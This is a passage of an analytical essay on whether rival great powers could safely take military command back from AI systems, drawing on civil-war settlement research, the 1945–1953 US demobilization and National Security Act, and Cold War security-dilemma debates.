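No outside power is strong enough to protect two great powers from each other while they disarm. A weaker state could carry messages or send observers, but it could not punish a violation. Even strong states may hesitate to confront a great power to protect another state. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The United States and Britain did not promise to fight for those borders, and in 2014 Russia seized Crimea.

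But great powers would not have to take the risk that ruins most civil-war settlements. If two of them took command back from their AI systems, each would still have its own territory and army, and perhaps nuclear weapons that could deter an invasion much as an outside guarantor would. Disarming would therefore probably be easier for them than the civil-war record suggests. They would be most exposed where nuclear threats are least believable, such as over a distant ally or a disputed island, and during the years it might take to rebuild human staffs.

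Leaving both AI systems in command might not be stable either. Powell shows that a state may prefer war if deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's argument to warn of a preemptive war before one state develops an AI far more capable than people. That situation has no precedent, so the warning rests on theory alone.

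Without a guarantor, the rivals need an arrangement that each could survive if the other cheated. One such arrangement is to disarm in stages, as Jervis suggested. A faction that must disband its whole army is defenseless after the final stage, but a great power returning command to humans need never become defenseless, so it could stop where it was if its rival cheated.

Returning command from AI to humans in stages works only if that command can be divided. Fearon notes that a territorial concession creates a commitment problem only when even the smallest transferable piece would abruptly shift the military balance. An AI system that coordinates aircraft, submarines and missiles might likewise lose most of its value as soon as humans took back control of any one of them. The first step would then carry most of the risk.

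Each side could also keep a reserve. Walter found that the more strength the parties to a settlement kept, the weaker the outside guarantee could be. The 1972 agreement in Sudan divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners, and its guarantee was little more than a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie. The agreement lasted until 1983, when war broke out again. In Lebanon in 1958, by contrast, the political terms were weak and the United States stationed 14,000 troops.

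Rivals that use AI to command their forces could store those systems instead of destroying them, so that either state could switch its own back on if the other cheated. But stored systems would also make breakout easier, in which a state secretly or suddenly restores a capability it had agreed to give up. Trained human staffs would be a safer reserve, because they would let a state fight without its AI system and would not help it cheat.

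A state also has to detect cheating in time to respond. In the civil wars Walter studied, factions assumed that their enemies could hide or buy weapons despite any agreement, and demands to disarm often made them more afraid. They felt safer when each side kept weapons that the other could see. AI command is much harder to observe than weapons. Inspectors can count tanks in a camp, but a headquarters looks much the same whether its officers are making decisions or passing on a machine's. Building a new tank army takes months or years, which gives the other side time to respond, but a stored AI system might be back in command within hours.

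## What the United States dismantled and kept, 1945 to 1953

A state that has disbanded an army needs time to raise another, as the United States found after the Second World War. More than 12 million Americans were in uniform when the fighting stopped in 1945, and fewer than 1.6 million remained when demobilization officially ended on June 30, 1947, according to *The Formative Years*, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's official history of the period. After the Korean War began in 1950, the country took two years to get back to 3.6 million.

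Earlier American wars had ended in much the same way. *U.S. National Security* (Jablonsky, Steel and colleagues, 1997) describes a weak central government that expanded in wartime, contracted after every conflict, and kept a small volunteer military between wars. As late as 1938, the US Army was smaller than Romania's.

In 1945 the United States began to demobilize, as it had after earlier wars. It closed its wartime intelligence service, let conscription lapse and cut defense spending by almost nine tenths. But it had a new intelligence agency by 1947 and a new draft law by 1948, and spending began to rise again later that year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the wartime committee of the heads of the armed services, never stopped work, and Congress gave it a permanent legal basis in 1947. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to rivalry with the Soviet Union. Congress set up the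 national security state's permanent peacetime military, intelligence and planning institutions in 1947, but the large permanent forces came only after June 1950.

### Wartime intelligence under three names

From 1942 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS) ran American spies, saboteurs and intelligence analysts. Its director, William Donovan, wanted a permanent successor that would report to the president. In February 1945 the *Chicago Tribune* obtained his plan and warned that such a service would pry into the lives of citizens at home. On September 20, 1945, Truman signed an order that closed the OSS at the end of the month.

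The order broke up the OSS without ending its work. The analysts moved to the State Department, and the spies moved to the War Department, which kept them working as the Strategic Services Unit. Truman soon complained about the uncoordinated reports he received from different departments. On January 22, 1946, less than four months after the OSS closed, he created the Central Intelligence Group by directive. It had no budget of its own and borrowed its staff from the State, War and Navy departments. Later that year it took over the War Department's spies.

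The group could not last long in that form because a 1944 law barred presidents from funding their own agencies for more than a year unless Congress had voted money for them. The *National Security Act of 1947* (1947) replaced the group with the Central Intelligence Agency, which was to coordinate, evaluate and circulate intelligence while the departments went on collecting their own.

The *Tribune*'s fear had a lasting effect on the agency's powers. Truman's 1946 directive had already ruled out police, law enforcement and internal security functions. Congress repeated the ban in the statute and added that the agency could not issue subpoenas, but it was much less careful about what the agency might do abroad. The last item in the agency's list of duties let the National Security Council, a new committee under the president, assign "such other functions and duties related to intelligence"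 as it saw fit. The Council gave the agency its first covert propaganda mission in December 1947 and added sabotage and subversion the following June. Officials later relied on that last item as the legal basis for such operations.

The OSS is only a partial example of a wartime institution that a government abolished and then had to recreate. It lost its name and its director, and its staff shrank, but its espionage branch moved from one parent organization to the next without a break, which probably made it much easier to revive a central agency.

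### The draft

The Army had planned to send soldiers home in an order set by points for length of service, combat, time overseas and parenthood. *Peace Becomes Cold War, 1945-1950*, from the U.S. Army Office of the Chief of Military History, describes how public pressure upset the plan. The Army released half of its eight million troops by the end of 1945. When it slowed the return of the rest in early 1946 to meet its duties abroad, soldiers demonstrated in the Philippines, China, England, France, Germany, Hawaii and California. Over the next six months, the Army more than halved its remaining strength. It also stopped calling up draftees, and the draft law expired on March 31, 1947.

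In October 1945 Truman asked Congress for universal military training, which would build a reserve of trained young men so that the country could keep its standing forces small. A commission under the physicist Karl Compton set out the details in May 1947. Every able-bodied man of 17 or 18 would do six months of basic training and then serve in the reserves or the National Guard, or meet the obligation in some other way. The program would cost about $1.75 billion a year. Opponents called it peacetime conscription in disguise, alien to American tradition and likely to militarize society. Many officers, especially in the Navy, also had private doubts, because after Pearl Harbor they wanted forces that could fight at once. Congress put the proposal off, and by January 1950 Truman had left it out of his budget.

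A communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 changed the American mood. On March 17 Truman asked Congress to restore the draft temporarily. On June 24, after almost fifteen months without a draft law, he signed a new Selective Service Act that made men aged 19 to 25 liable for 21 months of service. The Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin the same day.

The government at first made little use of its new power to draft men. It drafted about 30,000 in late 1948 and early 1949, then stopped because enough men were volunteering, some of them presumably to avoid the draft. The law was about to expire when North Korea attacked in June 1950, and Congress hurriedly extended it. The government drafted about 220,000 men in 1950 and more than 550,000 in 1951. Congress kept renewing the draft until 1973.

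### The Joint Chiefs and the fight over unification

Roosevelt set up the Joint Chiefs of Staff in January 1942 so that the American services would have a counterpart to the British Chiefs of Staff. The committee had no charter or statutory basis. It reported straight to the president, largely bypassing the civilian secretaries of war and the navy, and it had more influence over strategy than any other body. Critics worried about civilian control but, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's history, had to admit the chiefs were useful. The committee's authority had grown out of wartime practice, and the president could have ended it simply by saying so.

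Truman never gave that word, although he did consider replacing the committee. In the last years of the war, the Army began to press for a single defense department with one civilian secretary and one military chief of staff over all the services. Truman agreed at first. As a senator he had investigated wartime contracts and been shocked by the "appalling waste" in the separate departments, and he hoped merging them would save money. On December 19, 1945, he asked Congress for a single department and a single chief.

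The Navy resisted because it suspected that a unified air force would take its aircraft, and the Marine Corps thought that the Army would absorb it. The services had fought off such schemes before. Congress had considered about 50 reorganization bills since 1921, and only one had reached the House floor, where it lost 153 to 135 in 1932. James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, answered the Army with a plan drawn up by his friend Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker. It kept the military departments separate and linked them through boards and committees, with a national security council at the top to coordinate diplomacy and military policy. Much of the structure that lasted came from this attempt to prevent a merger.

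By June 1946 Truman had dropped the plan for a single chief of staff and proposed to establish the Joint Chiefs of Staff by law. The Army and Navy still could not agree on who should fly patrol planes from land bases or what role the Marines should have. In November Forrestal brought the two sides together, and in January 1947 he and Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, sent Truman a compromise in which the Army made most of the concessions. Truman signed the National Security Act on July 26, 1947.

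### What the 1947 act created

Most of the bodies in the act had wartime or earlier predecessors. Congress made them permanent and placed limits on nearly all of them.

| Body | What came before it | Limits in the 1947 act |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | A coordinating committee of the State, War and Navy departments, from 1944 | Could only advise the president |
| Central Intelligence Agency | OSS, then the Central Intelligence Group | No police, subpoena, law enforcement or internal security powers |
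| National Security Resources Board, to plan economic mobilization | Wartime production and mobilization agencies | Could only advise the president |
| Secretary of Defense | None | "General" authority only; three special assistants; no military staff |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | The same committee, from 1942 | No chairman; a Joint Staff of at most 100 officers |
| Department of the Air Force | Army Air Forces | The Navy and Marines kept their own aircraft |
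| Munitions Board | Army and Navy Munitions Board, from 1922 | No decision without the consent of every service |
| Research and Development Board | Wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development | No decision without the consent of every service |

The weakest part of the structure was the office of the Secretary of Defense. He headed a "National Military Establishment" that was not an executive department, although the Army, Navy and Air Force beneath him were. The service secretaries kept every power that Congress had not expressly given to him, sat with him on the National Security Council, and could take budget disputes directly to the president as long as they told the Secretary of Defense first. He had no deputy, and the U.S. Army Office of the Chief of Military History concludes that he could do little more than encourage the services to cooperate.

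After Patterson declined the post of secretary of defense for personal reasons, Truman gave it to Forrestal, who had done as much as anyone to make it weak. Shortly before taking office, Forrestal told a friend that the job would probably be "the greatest cemetery for dead cats in history." He took office on September 17, 1947, over an organization with 2.3 million military and civilian personnel and an annual budget of about $10 billion.

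### The fear of a garrison state

In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell described a "garrison state," a society in which specialists in violence are the most powerful group and life is organized around preparing for war. Many Americans worried in the late 1940s that their country might become one. Hanson Baldwin, a prominent military journalist whom Jablonsky and colleagues quote, warned that total war required total preparation, and that such preparation would distort politics and the economy before a war as well as after one. Critics of the National Security Act complained that it would militarize foreign policy by giving the armed services a regular voice in it.

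Congress wrote several safeguards into the act. The Secretary of Defense had to be a civilian who had not been on active duty as a regular officer for ten years. He could have military aides but not a military staff, because some members of Congress feared a "super secretary" surrounded by a general staff on the Prussian model. The Joint Staff was to draw its officers in roughly equal numbers from the three services, and its director had to be junior to all the chiefs. An officer who became director of the CIA could neither command troops nor take orders from the services. In the act's declaration of policy, Congress said it intended to provide unified direction of the armed forces under civilian control "but not to merge them."

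It is hard to tell how much of this came from fear of militarism. The Navy wanted a weak secretary and a small Joint Staff for its own reasons, and it could defend both as ways to protect civilian control. The bans on domestic policing by the CIA are better evidence of the fear, because no service had much to gain from them. A weak Secretary of Defense also had drawbacks for anyone worried about military influence, since he was the civilian responsible for controlling the services.

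### The 1949 amendments

Forrestal changed his mind after less than two years in office. The services could not agree on how to divide the budget or which of them should carry out atomic bombing, and he lacked the power to settle these disputes. On March 24, 1949, days before he left office, he told a Senate committee that "my position on the question has changed" and asked for much of the authority he had once helped to withhold. Carl Vinson, the Navy's chief ally in the House, tried to delay the bill, and his committee voted 13 to 12 to suspend hearings on it. Truman got around him by threatening to make most of the changes under his own power to reorganize the government, and he signed the amendments into law on August 10.

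The 1949 amendments to the National Security Act turned the National Military Establishment into the Department of Defense and reduced the Army, Navy and Air Force to military departments within it. The 1947 act had given the secretary of defense "general direction, authority, and control," and Congress struck out the word "general" to give him full authority. He also gained a deputy and three assistant secretaries, one of whom, the comptroller, gave him firmer control of the budget. The service secretaries lost their seats on the National Security Council and their right to take recommendations directly to the president, but they gained the right to take them to Congress.

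Congress relaxed its limits on the military side without removing them. It gave the Joint Chiefs a full-time chairman but denied him a vote. It also raised the ceiling on the Joint Staff from 100 officers to 210, though Truman had asked it to remove the ceiling. The new secretary, Louis Johnson, pointed out that the missing vote hardly mattered, because the chiefs gave advice and did not decide anything by voting.

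### Spending before Korea

This reorganization took place on small budgets. Truman wanted to balance the federal budget and pay down the war debt, so he estimated the government's revenue, subtracted its other expenses, and gave the services what was left. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's history calls this the "remainder method." Under it, higher spending on farm support or veterans' benefits could shrink the armed forces even if their tasks had not changed.

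The spending figures below come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. The troop numbers are the Defense Department's counts for the last day of each fiscal year. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so the 1950 line shows the peacetime military as it stood five days after North Korea's attack.

| Fiscal year ending June 30 | Defense spending ($ billions) | Share of GDP | Troops on active duty (millions) |
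|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.7 | 1.7% | 0.5 |
| 1945 | 83.0 | 37.5% | 12.1 |
| 1946 | 42.7 | 19.2% | 3.0 |
| 1947 | 12.8 | 5.5% | 1.6 |
| 1948 | 9.1 | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| 1949 | 13.2 | 4.9% | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 13.7 | 5.0% | 1.5 |
| 1951 | 23.6 | 7.4% | 3.2 |
| 1952 | 46.1 | 13.2% | 3.6 |
| 1953 | 52.8 | 14.2% | 3.6 |
| 1954 | 49.3 | 13.1% | 3.3 |
| 1955 | 42.7 | 10.8% | 2.9 |
| 1956 | 42.5 | 10.0% | 2.8 |
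| 1957 | 45.4 | 10.1% | 2.8 |

Even at its postwar low in 1948, defense spending took about twice the share of the economy that it had in 1940. But the Army had shrunk from 91 divisions at the end of the war to ten in mid-1947. All ten were understrength, and only two were organized for combat. About half the Army was overseas, mostly occupying Germany and Japan. The Air Force nominally had 63 combat groups, but only 11 were fully operational.

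Spending rose after the Czechoslovak takeover, when Forrestal persuaded Truman to ask for extra money, and then leveled off. In the summer of 1949, during a recession, Truman set a ceiling of about $13 billion for the fiscal year beginning in July 1950. A committee of senior officials reported that this amount would keep the forces at about their existing strength, but that further cuts would bring "grave risks." The Joint Chiefs warned that they might be unable to respond to an emergency, but they did not ask for a change in national policy.

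The officials had written their report before news broke in September that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. With the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy long deadlocked, American planners had counted on their atomic monopoly to make up for small conventional forces. The Chinese Communists completed their victory over the Nationalists in the same months. Neither event changed the spending ceiling. In the budget he sent to Congress on January 9, 1950, Truman requested $13.1 billion for an Army of 10 divisions, a Navy with 7 heavy carriers, an Air Force of 48 groups, and a total of about 1.5 million troops.

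Pressure for more defense money grew by spring, but the sums were modest. On March 29 Dwight Eisenhower, by then a private citizen, told senators he would add perhaps $500 million. Johnson, who had built his reputation on cutting costs, got Truman's approval for $350 million more. The House then passed a bill for $12.9 billion. Johnson had already told the services in February to plan the following year's budget under the same $13 billion ceiling, and in March the budget director, Frank Pace, thought balancing the budget might require even tighter limits.

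### NSC-68

Truman had meanwhile ordered a review that came to challenge Johnson's spending cuts. On January 31, 1950, when Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, he asked the State and Defense departments to reexamine American aims and plans in light of Soviet nuclear weapons. Paul Nitze, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff, led a group of ten officials that finished the review in about ten weeks. Johnson had wanted it to focus on the consequences of the hydrogen bomb, and the Defense members at first avoided anything that would challenge his cuts. The State Department members pressed them to go further because they thought weak conventional forces left the country dependent on nuclear weapons.

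The result was the National Security Council's *A Report to the President* (1950), dated April 7 and better known by its file number, NSC-68. It projected that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, which it judged enough for a devastating surprise attack, and it called for a rapid buildup of American and allied strength before then. It gave no cost estimate. Nitze later recalled that he had estimated about $40 billion a year and that Secretary of State Acheson had told him to leave the figure out.

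When Truman received the report, he passed it to the National Security Council without adopting it and asked which programs its drafters had in mind and what they would cost. *NSC-68*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, reports that Nitze hoped the president would make the document public to build support for higher spending. The report stayed secret until the 1970s. Two months after Truman first read it, the $13 billion budget was still going through Congress.

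### The Korean War buildup

North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950, and Truman decided within days to send American troops. The first ground unit to meet the North Koreans, about 540 men from occupation duty in Japan, could not stop their tanks. On August 28 Congress finished work on a regular defense budget of $13.3 billion, but members already knew they would soon vote on a supplement of roughly $10 billion. Other supplements followed. Truman approved NSC-68 as policy at the end of September. The final defense budget for that fiscal year was more than three times what he had requested in January.

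Actual spending lagged because the government pays for aircraft and tanks over the years it takes to build them. It reached $23.6 billion in fiscal 1951 and peaked at $52.8 billion in fiscal 1953. The armed forces more than doubled in a year, mostly through the draft and the recall of reservists.

The emergency also led Congress to waive one of the 1947 safeguards. In September 1950 Truman dismissed Johnson and wanted General George Marshall to replace him. Marshall had been on active duty within the previous ten years, so Congress passed a special law to let him serve. Congress kept the general rule and did not make another exception until 2017.

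Much of the money went to forces that did not fight in Korea. Truman sent four more Army divisions to Europe in 1951, while the government expanded the Air Force and the production of nuclear weapons. This helps to explain why the armistice of July 1953 did not bring a demobilization like that of 1946. Military spending fell by about a fifth between fiscal 1953 and fiscal 1956, to $42.5 billion, and then began to rise again. The 1956 figure was three times that of 1950, or about 2.7 times after adjusting for consumer prices, and it equaled 10 percent of GDP, twice the 1950 share. In June 1957 the United States still had 2.8 million troops on active duty, nearly twice as many as just before the war.

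## Whether rivalry with the Soviet Union was the cause

Rivalry with the Soviet Union is the obvious explanation for both the institutions of 1947 and the large standing forces that followed the outbreak of the Korean War. Historians and political scientists have proposed several others, and an explanation that fits the institutions may not fit the forces. The cause matters for demilitarizing because, if rivalry alone preserved the wartime state, a settlement with the Soviet Union should have been enough to undo it.

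### Pearl Harbor and the 1947 law

Douglas Stuart's *Creating the National Security State* (2008) traces the National Security Act of 1947 to disputes over the lessons of Pearl Harbor and the Second World War. In December 1941 the Army and the Navy had separate commands in Hawaii and did not reliably share intelligence. The congressional committee that investigated the attack recommended in 1946 that the services put each outpost under one commander and merge their intelligence work. Supporters of the bill used "Remember Pearl Harbor!" as a refrain in Congress.

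Reformers had wanted better coordination among the State, War and Navy departments for decades without getting it. Mabee (2010), in *Historical Institutionalism and Foreign Policy Analysis*, recounts that in 1919 Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, proposed a joint war-planning body for the three departments. His letter went to the wrong address and nobody opened it. Mabee thinks the idea failed between the wars because poor coordination had not yet led to a disaster.

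The timing favors Stuart, since the Army was already pressing for a single defense department when the Soviet Union was still an ally. But by the time Congress voted, Truman had asked it for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, and suspicion of Moscow was evident throughout the debate. In Mabee's account, the Soviet threat kept the memory of Pearl Harbor alive. Inboden (2017), in *The National Security Act Turns 70*, describes the law as both a response to the last war and preparation for the next contest.

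Stuart's explanation accounts better for the design of the institutions than for how presidents used them. Truman had opposed the National Security Council because he feared it would turn the presidency into something like a cabinet government. He told its members at their first meeting that they were purely advisory, and then stayed away for most of the next year. He attended 12 of the Council's 57 meetings before the Korean War, but 62 of the 71 held after it began. The CIA's covert operations were also more a response to the Cold War than to Pearl Harbor, since the Council ordered the first of them to counter Soviet propaganda.

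### Ratchets and self-defending agencies

The economic historian Robert Higgs thinks the war itself could have left a larger state behind, whoever the next enemy was. His *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) describes a ratchet effect, in which state power grows during a crisis and then shrinks, but not to its former level. Higgs cares less about budgets than about what the government has authority to do. In an emergency, people get used to controls they would once have rejected, and some officials and businesses come to depend on those controls.

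The American record after the First World War supports part of this. The government gave up its wartime organizations much more readily than its wartime legal powers. President Wilson closed the War Industries Board, which had directed arms production, within two months of the armistice, and the government returned the railroads to their owners in March 1920. But several wartime laws stayed in force. Roosevelt relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 when he closed the banks in 1933, and in May 1940 he revived an advisory commission under a 1916 law that Congress had never repealed.

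A general tendency of wars to enlarge the state cannot explain why the US armed forces were so much larger, relative to their prewar size, after the Second World War than after the First. The United States had about 180,000 people on active duty in 1916 and about 250,000 in 1923, an increase of some 40 percent. It had about 330,000 in 1939 and 1.4 million in 1948, more than four times as many. Occupation duties in Germany and Japan account for some of the difference, and the growing rivalry with Moscow probably accounts for much of the rest.

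Higgs's critics also doubt that crises explain as much of the growth of government as he believes. In *The Growth of the Federal Government in the 1920s* (1996), the economist Randall Holcombe found that, excluding the costs of the war, the federal government grew substantially in a decade with no national emergency. If government was growing anyway, some of the growth that seems to be left over from a crisis would have happened without it.

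The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Flawed by Design* (1999) that executive branch officials shape a national security agency when they create it, mostly to protect their own departments, and that its early design is then very hard to change. Members of Congress seldom intervene because few voters reward them for it. The Navy's success in weakening the Secretary of Defense in 1947 fits her account well. Mabee accepts it as far as it goes, but objects that it does not explain why the reform succeeded in 1947 after decades of failure.

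His own approach, historical institutionalism, is to find moments when a shock makes major change possible and then study why the result lasts. An institution can last because other organizations have adapted to it or because someone would lose power without it. Both happened with the National Security Council. Departments learned to work through it, and presidents from Kennedy on used its staff to run foreign policy from the White House. Seven of the 11 official reports on the subject between the Second World War and 1972 recommended new ways to put the State Department back in charge, but presidents mostly ignored them. The staff grew from about 20 professionals in the early 1960s to about 100 under George W. Bush, and reportedly more than doubled under Obama.

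Officials' wish to preserve their agency is not enough to save it. In 1953 Eisenhower abolished the National Security Resources Board, the Munitions Board and the Research and Development Board. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was at its height, so the country plainly still needed mobilization planning and weapons research. These boards had little authority of their own, and no president or service depended on them as later presidents came to depend on the National Security Council's staff.

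### The politics of the buildup

The buildup after June 1950 also has competing explanations. Benjamin Fordham, a political scientist, argues in *Building the Cold War Consensus* (1998) that the Truman administration had to assemble a domestic coalition to pay for its foreign policy. Internationally oriented banks and industries already favored that policy. To win over conservatives who did not, the administration sacrificed much of its social program, including national health insurance, and gave in to demands for a campaign against radicals in the labor movement. Fordham supports this with a statistical analysis linking political support for Truman's foreign policy to economic interests.

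Curt Cardwell, in a book on NSC-68 reviewed in H-Diplo (2012), denies that American officials rushed to write the document because of the Soviet atomic bomb and the Communist victory in China. He emphasizes the "dollar gap." Western Europe was not earning enough dollars to pay for American goods, the Marshall Plan was due to end in 1952, and military aid offered another way to supply dollars.

The budget record strongly supports these critics on one point. Truman kept his $13 billion ceiling after both events, so a growing threat did not automatically produce more spending. But he abandoned it within weeks of the North Korean invasion. Fordham can explain why Congress agreed to pay for forces that had nothing to do with Korea, and what the administration gave up in return. It is much harder to believe that, without a war, the same coalition would have more than tripled the defense budget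 in a year.

Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, asked why the buildup was not larger. His *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) argues that the Soviet threat pushed the United States toward a powerful central state, but an old distrust of such states limited the change. Congress never adopted universal military training. Officials abandoned detailed peacetime planning of industry, and private companies took over most of the weapons work that government arsenals had once done. Eisenhower relied heavily on nuclear weapons partly because they cost less than large armies. Friedberg thinks this restraint helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union, which spent a much larger share of its economy on arms.

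His explanation assumes that rivalry was the main cause and describes what limited its effects. Its weak point is the comparison with the spending that the threat alone would have produced. Nobody can observe that amount, and the plans of Cold War officials are a poor substitute because people who ask for money usually ask for more than they expect to get.

### Comparing 1918, 1945 and 1991

Two other postwar periods help to separate the effects of rivalry from the effects of war. The United States faced no strong rival after November 1918, when Germany was beaten and Russia was in civil war, or after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

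| | After 1918 | After 1945 | After 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rival | None | The Soviet Union | None |
| Troops on active duty | About 4 million at the armistice; 0.25 million in 1923 | 12.1 million in 1945; 1.4 million in 1948; 3.6 million in 1952 | 2.0 million in 1990; 1.4 million in 2000 |
| Central institutions | Most closed within two years | Congress made them permanent | Nearly all stayed |

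The size of U.S. forces followed the rivalry fairly closely. After 1991 the United States cut its active-duty troops by about a third, and defense spending fell from about 5 percent of GDP in 1990 to about 3 percent in 2000. The institutions created in 1947 outlasted the rivalry. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced bills in 1991 and 1995 to abolish the CIA and give its work to the State Department, but neither passed. An anniversary essay in The American Interest lists only five major reorganizations of the national security system after 1947, in 1949, 1958, 1986, 2002 and 2004. None was a response to the Soviet collapse, and the last two added organizations.

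The forces did not return to their size before the Second World War either. According to the essay, the United States fought four wars in the fifteen years after the Berlin Wall fell, compared with two in the whole Cold War. A government with a large military and a worldwide network of bases may find new uses for them, as Higgs would expect. It may also have faced real new dangers. Three cases cannot settle this, and they differ in other ways. American troops had fought for less than two years when the First World War ended, while the institutions of 1947 had existed for 44 years when the Soviet Union broke up.

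Rivalry with the Soviet Union was probably necessary for the United States to keep large peacetime forces. It also helped to create institutions such as the CIA and gave them most of their work, but they did not need it to survive. A settlement with Moscow in 1950 might have saved the United States a great deal of money, and the CIA might still have stayed open.

### Whether both sides wanted only security

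Whether the two governments could have disarmed together depends on whether they acted out of fear or ambition. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, described what historians should find in the archives if both acted out of fear.

If the rivalry was a security dilemma, each government would have seen its own policy as a defense of the status quo. It would have regretted the conflict and looked for ways to calm it, while worrying that the other would mistake reasonableness for weakness. It would have passed up chances to expand unless it thought them vital to its safety. Fear of being cheated would have been the main obstacle to agreement, more than the actual disagreements. If each side could have read the other's files, much of the conflict would have disappeared.

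Conduct alone rarely shows whether a government acted from fear or greed, since either motive may lead it to seize the same province. Jervis also warns that the security dilemma is a tempting explanation for the wrong reasons. It makes everyone and no one responsible, which suits former enemies who want to reconcile.

Much of Stalin's conduct is hard to explain as defense. He tried to expand in northern Iran, Turkey and Korea. Jervis allows that security could explain his pressure on Turkey and that in Iran he may have wanted only oil, as the Western powers did. But success in either place would probably have led to more demands, and his approval of North Korea's attack is even harder to explain that way. Stalin held back elsewhere, most obviously in Greece, but mainly where he expected strong Western resistance. He seems to have approved the Korean invasion because he was convinced that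 the United States would not fight.

It is hard to say what would have reassured Stalin. Jervis thinks he would have felt safe only if American power had left Western Europe and much of the continent had become like Finland, independent at home but careful never to offend Moscow. In letters to his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the autumn of 1945, Stalin treated the British and Americans as hostile at heart and responsive only to firmness. He could not have accepted a world in which only capitalists knew how to build atomic bombs. He also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home, so a real relaxation of tension would have threatened that rule.

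Stalin's successors were less suspicious, but they did not accept the status quo either. In Vienna in 1961, Kennedy proposed to Khrushchev that their countries compete in ideas without touching each other's vital interests. Khrushchev answered that communism would spread because history was moving that way, and that nobody could confine it to the countries that already had it. Soviet leaders did not intend to risk what they held to hurry the process, and Jervis notes that the archives had revealed no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. But they still expected to gain from the spread of communism and thought it their duty to help it.

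American leaders, by contrast, would gladly have kept the world as it was, since they already had most of what they wanted, but they did not believe it would stay that way. A 1948 policy statement set the objective of reducing Soviet power and influence until they no longer threatened other countries, and Washington supported covert operations in Eastern Europe to that end. A 1952 State Department paper predicted that "one side will gain and the other will decline." The motive was defensive, but Soviet leaders could not have distinguished the resulting policy from an attempt to expand.

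Jervis concludes that the Cold War was at most a deep security dilemma, and he doubts even that because the Soviet Union would not have settled for the status quo. In his view "the root of the conflict at best was a clash of social systems," and even the best diplomacy could not have ended it. The conflict ended after Gorbachev stopped treating international politics as a class struggle.

Jervis does find ordinary security dilemmas inside the larger conflict. The Soviet army in Eastern Europe was bigger than it needed to be to control its allies, and its commanders arranged it for attack. He sees no sign that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked offensive after 1950, but Western governments had to allow for one and prepared more nuclear options, which then threatened the Soviet Union. A defensive posture would have served Moscow better, as Gorbachev eventually recognized. Earlier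 leaders kept the offensive posture because few civilians knew much about it and Brezhnev did not want to challenge the military.

### Leffler's account of mutual fear

The historian Melvyn Leffler is more sympathetic to the idea that fear drove both governments. *Reflections on Melvyn Leffler's Long Career* (2018), in Texas National Security Review, calls his *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) a field-defining work. According to the book, most of Truman's officials did not expect a Soviet attack. They worried that hungry and demoralized Europeans would turn to Communist parties and that Moscow would gain control of the continent's industry without a war.

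American officials also defined safety very broadly, to include bases far from home, friendly governments across the industrial parts of Europe and Asia, and a lead in atomic weapons. Leffler thinks they had good reasons to rebuild Western Europe and western Germany. But Germany had invaded Russia twice in thirty years, and its recovery under American protection was bound to alarm any Soviet government. Stalin responded by tightening his control of Eastern Europe and blockading Berlin, which confirmed American fears.

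Leffler gives weight to signs of Soviet caution. Soviet troops left Czechoslovakia in late 1945, and by May 1946 they had also left northern Iran, Manchuria and the Danish island of Bornholm. In *Inside Enemy Archives* (1996), an essay on newly opened records, he argued that Soviet leaders cared mostly about protecting their borders and keeping power, and had no plan for world revolution.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks Leffler understates both the Soviet threat and how strong American officials believed the Soviet Union was. Jervis points out that Stalin sounded more optimistic than afraid in a speech to the Politburo in March 1948, although many historians say the Marshall Plan frightened him badly. Jervis adds that Soviet conduct also alarmed Canadian and Western European leaders, which makes it unlikely that Washington invented the danger to cover its own ambitions.

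Jervis and Leffler both think that American leaders acted out of a sense of vulnerability and that their methods made it hard for Moscow to feel safe. They differ mainly over whether Stalin would have stopped at a secure border if someone had offered him one. The withdrawals of 1946 do not settle this question, because he might have left Iran from caution, under American and British pressure, or because he cared about it less than about Poland. Jervis concedes that even complete Soviet records might not show how Stalin would have answered such an offer, since nobody made one.

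### Overestimating the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union demobilized too. According to figures that Khrushchev released in 1960, its forces fell from about 11.4 million in May 1945 to 2.9 million in 1948, a cut of three quarters. He had an interest in making the Soviet Union look peaceful, but one would expect a sharp reduction from a devastated country that badly needed workers. The reduction was weak evidence of peaceful aims, because a government that wanted to expand later would also have sent its soldiers home to rebuild.

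Western officials and newspapers spoke for years of 175 Soviet divisions that could sweep to the English Channel. In *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that only about a third of these divisions were at full strength, another third were partly manned, and the rest were skeleton units. Soviet divisions were also smaller than American ones. Many troops were busy with occupation and reconstruction, and much of the army's transport still used horses. Some units were tearing up the railroads in eastern Germany that an invasion of the West would have needed. Evangelista concluded that the army of the late 1940s could not have carried out the attack that Western publics feared.

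Pentagon analysts had reached a similar conclusion in the early 1960s. The Soviet army had perhaps twice as many soldiers as the American army but supposedly more than ten times as many divisions. Either the Soviet Union could run an army far more efficiently than the United States could, or the two armies meant very different things by a division. When the analysts compared soldiers and equipment instead of divisions, they found that the two alliances' ground forces in Europe were roughly equal.

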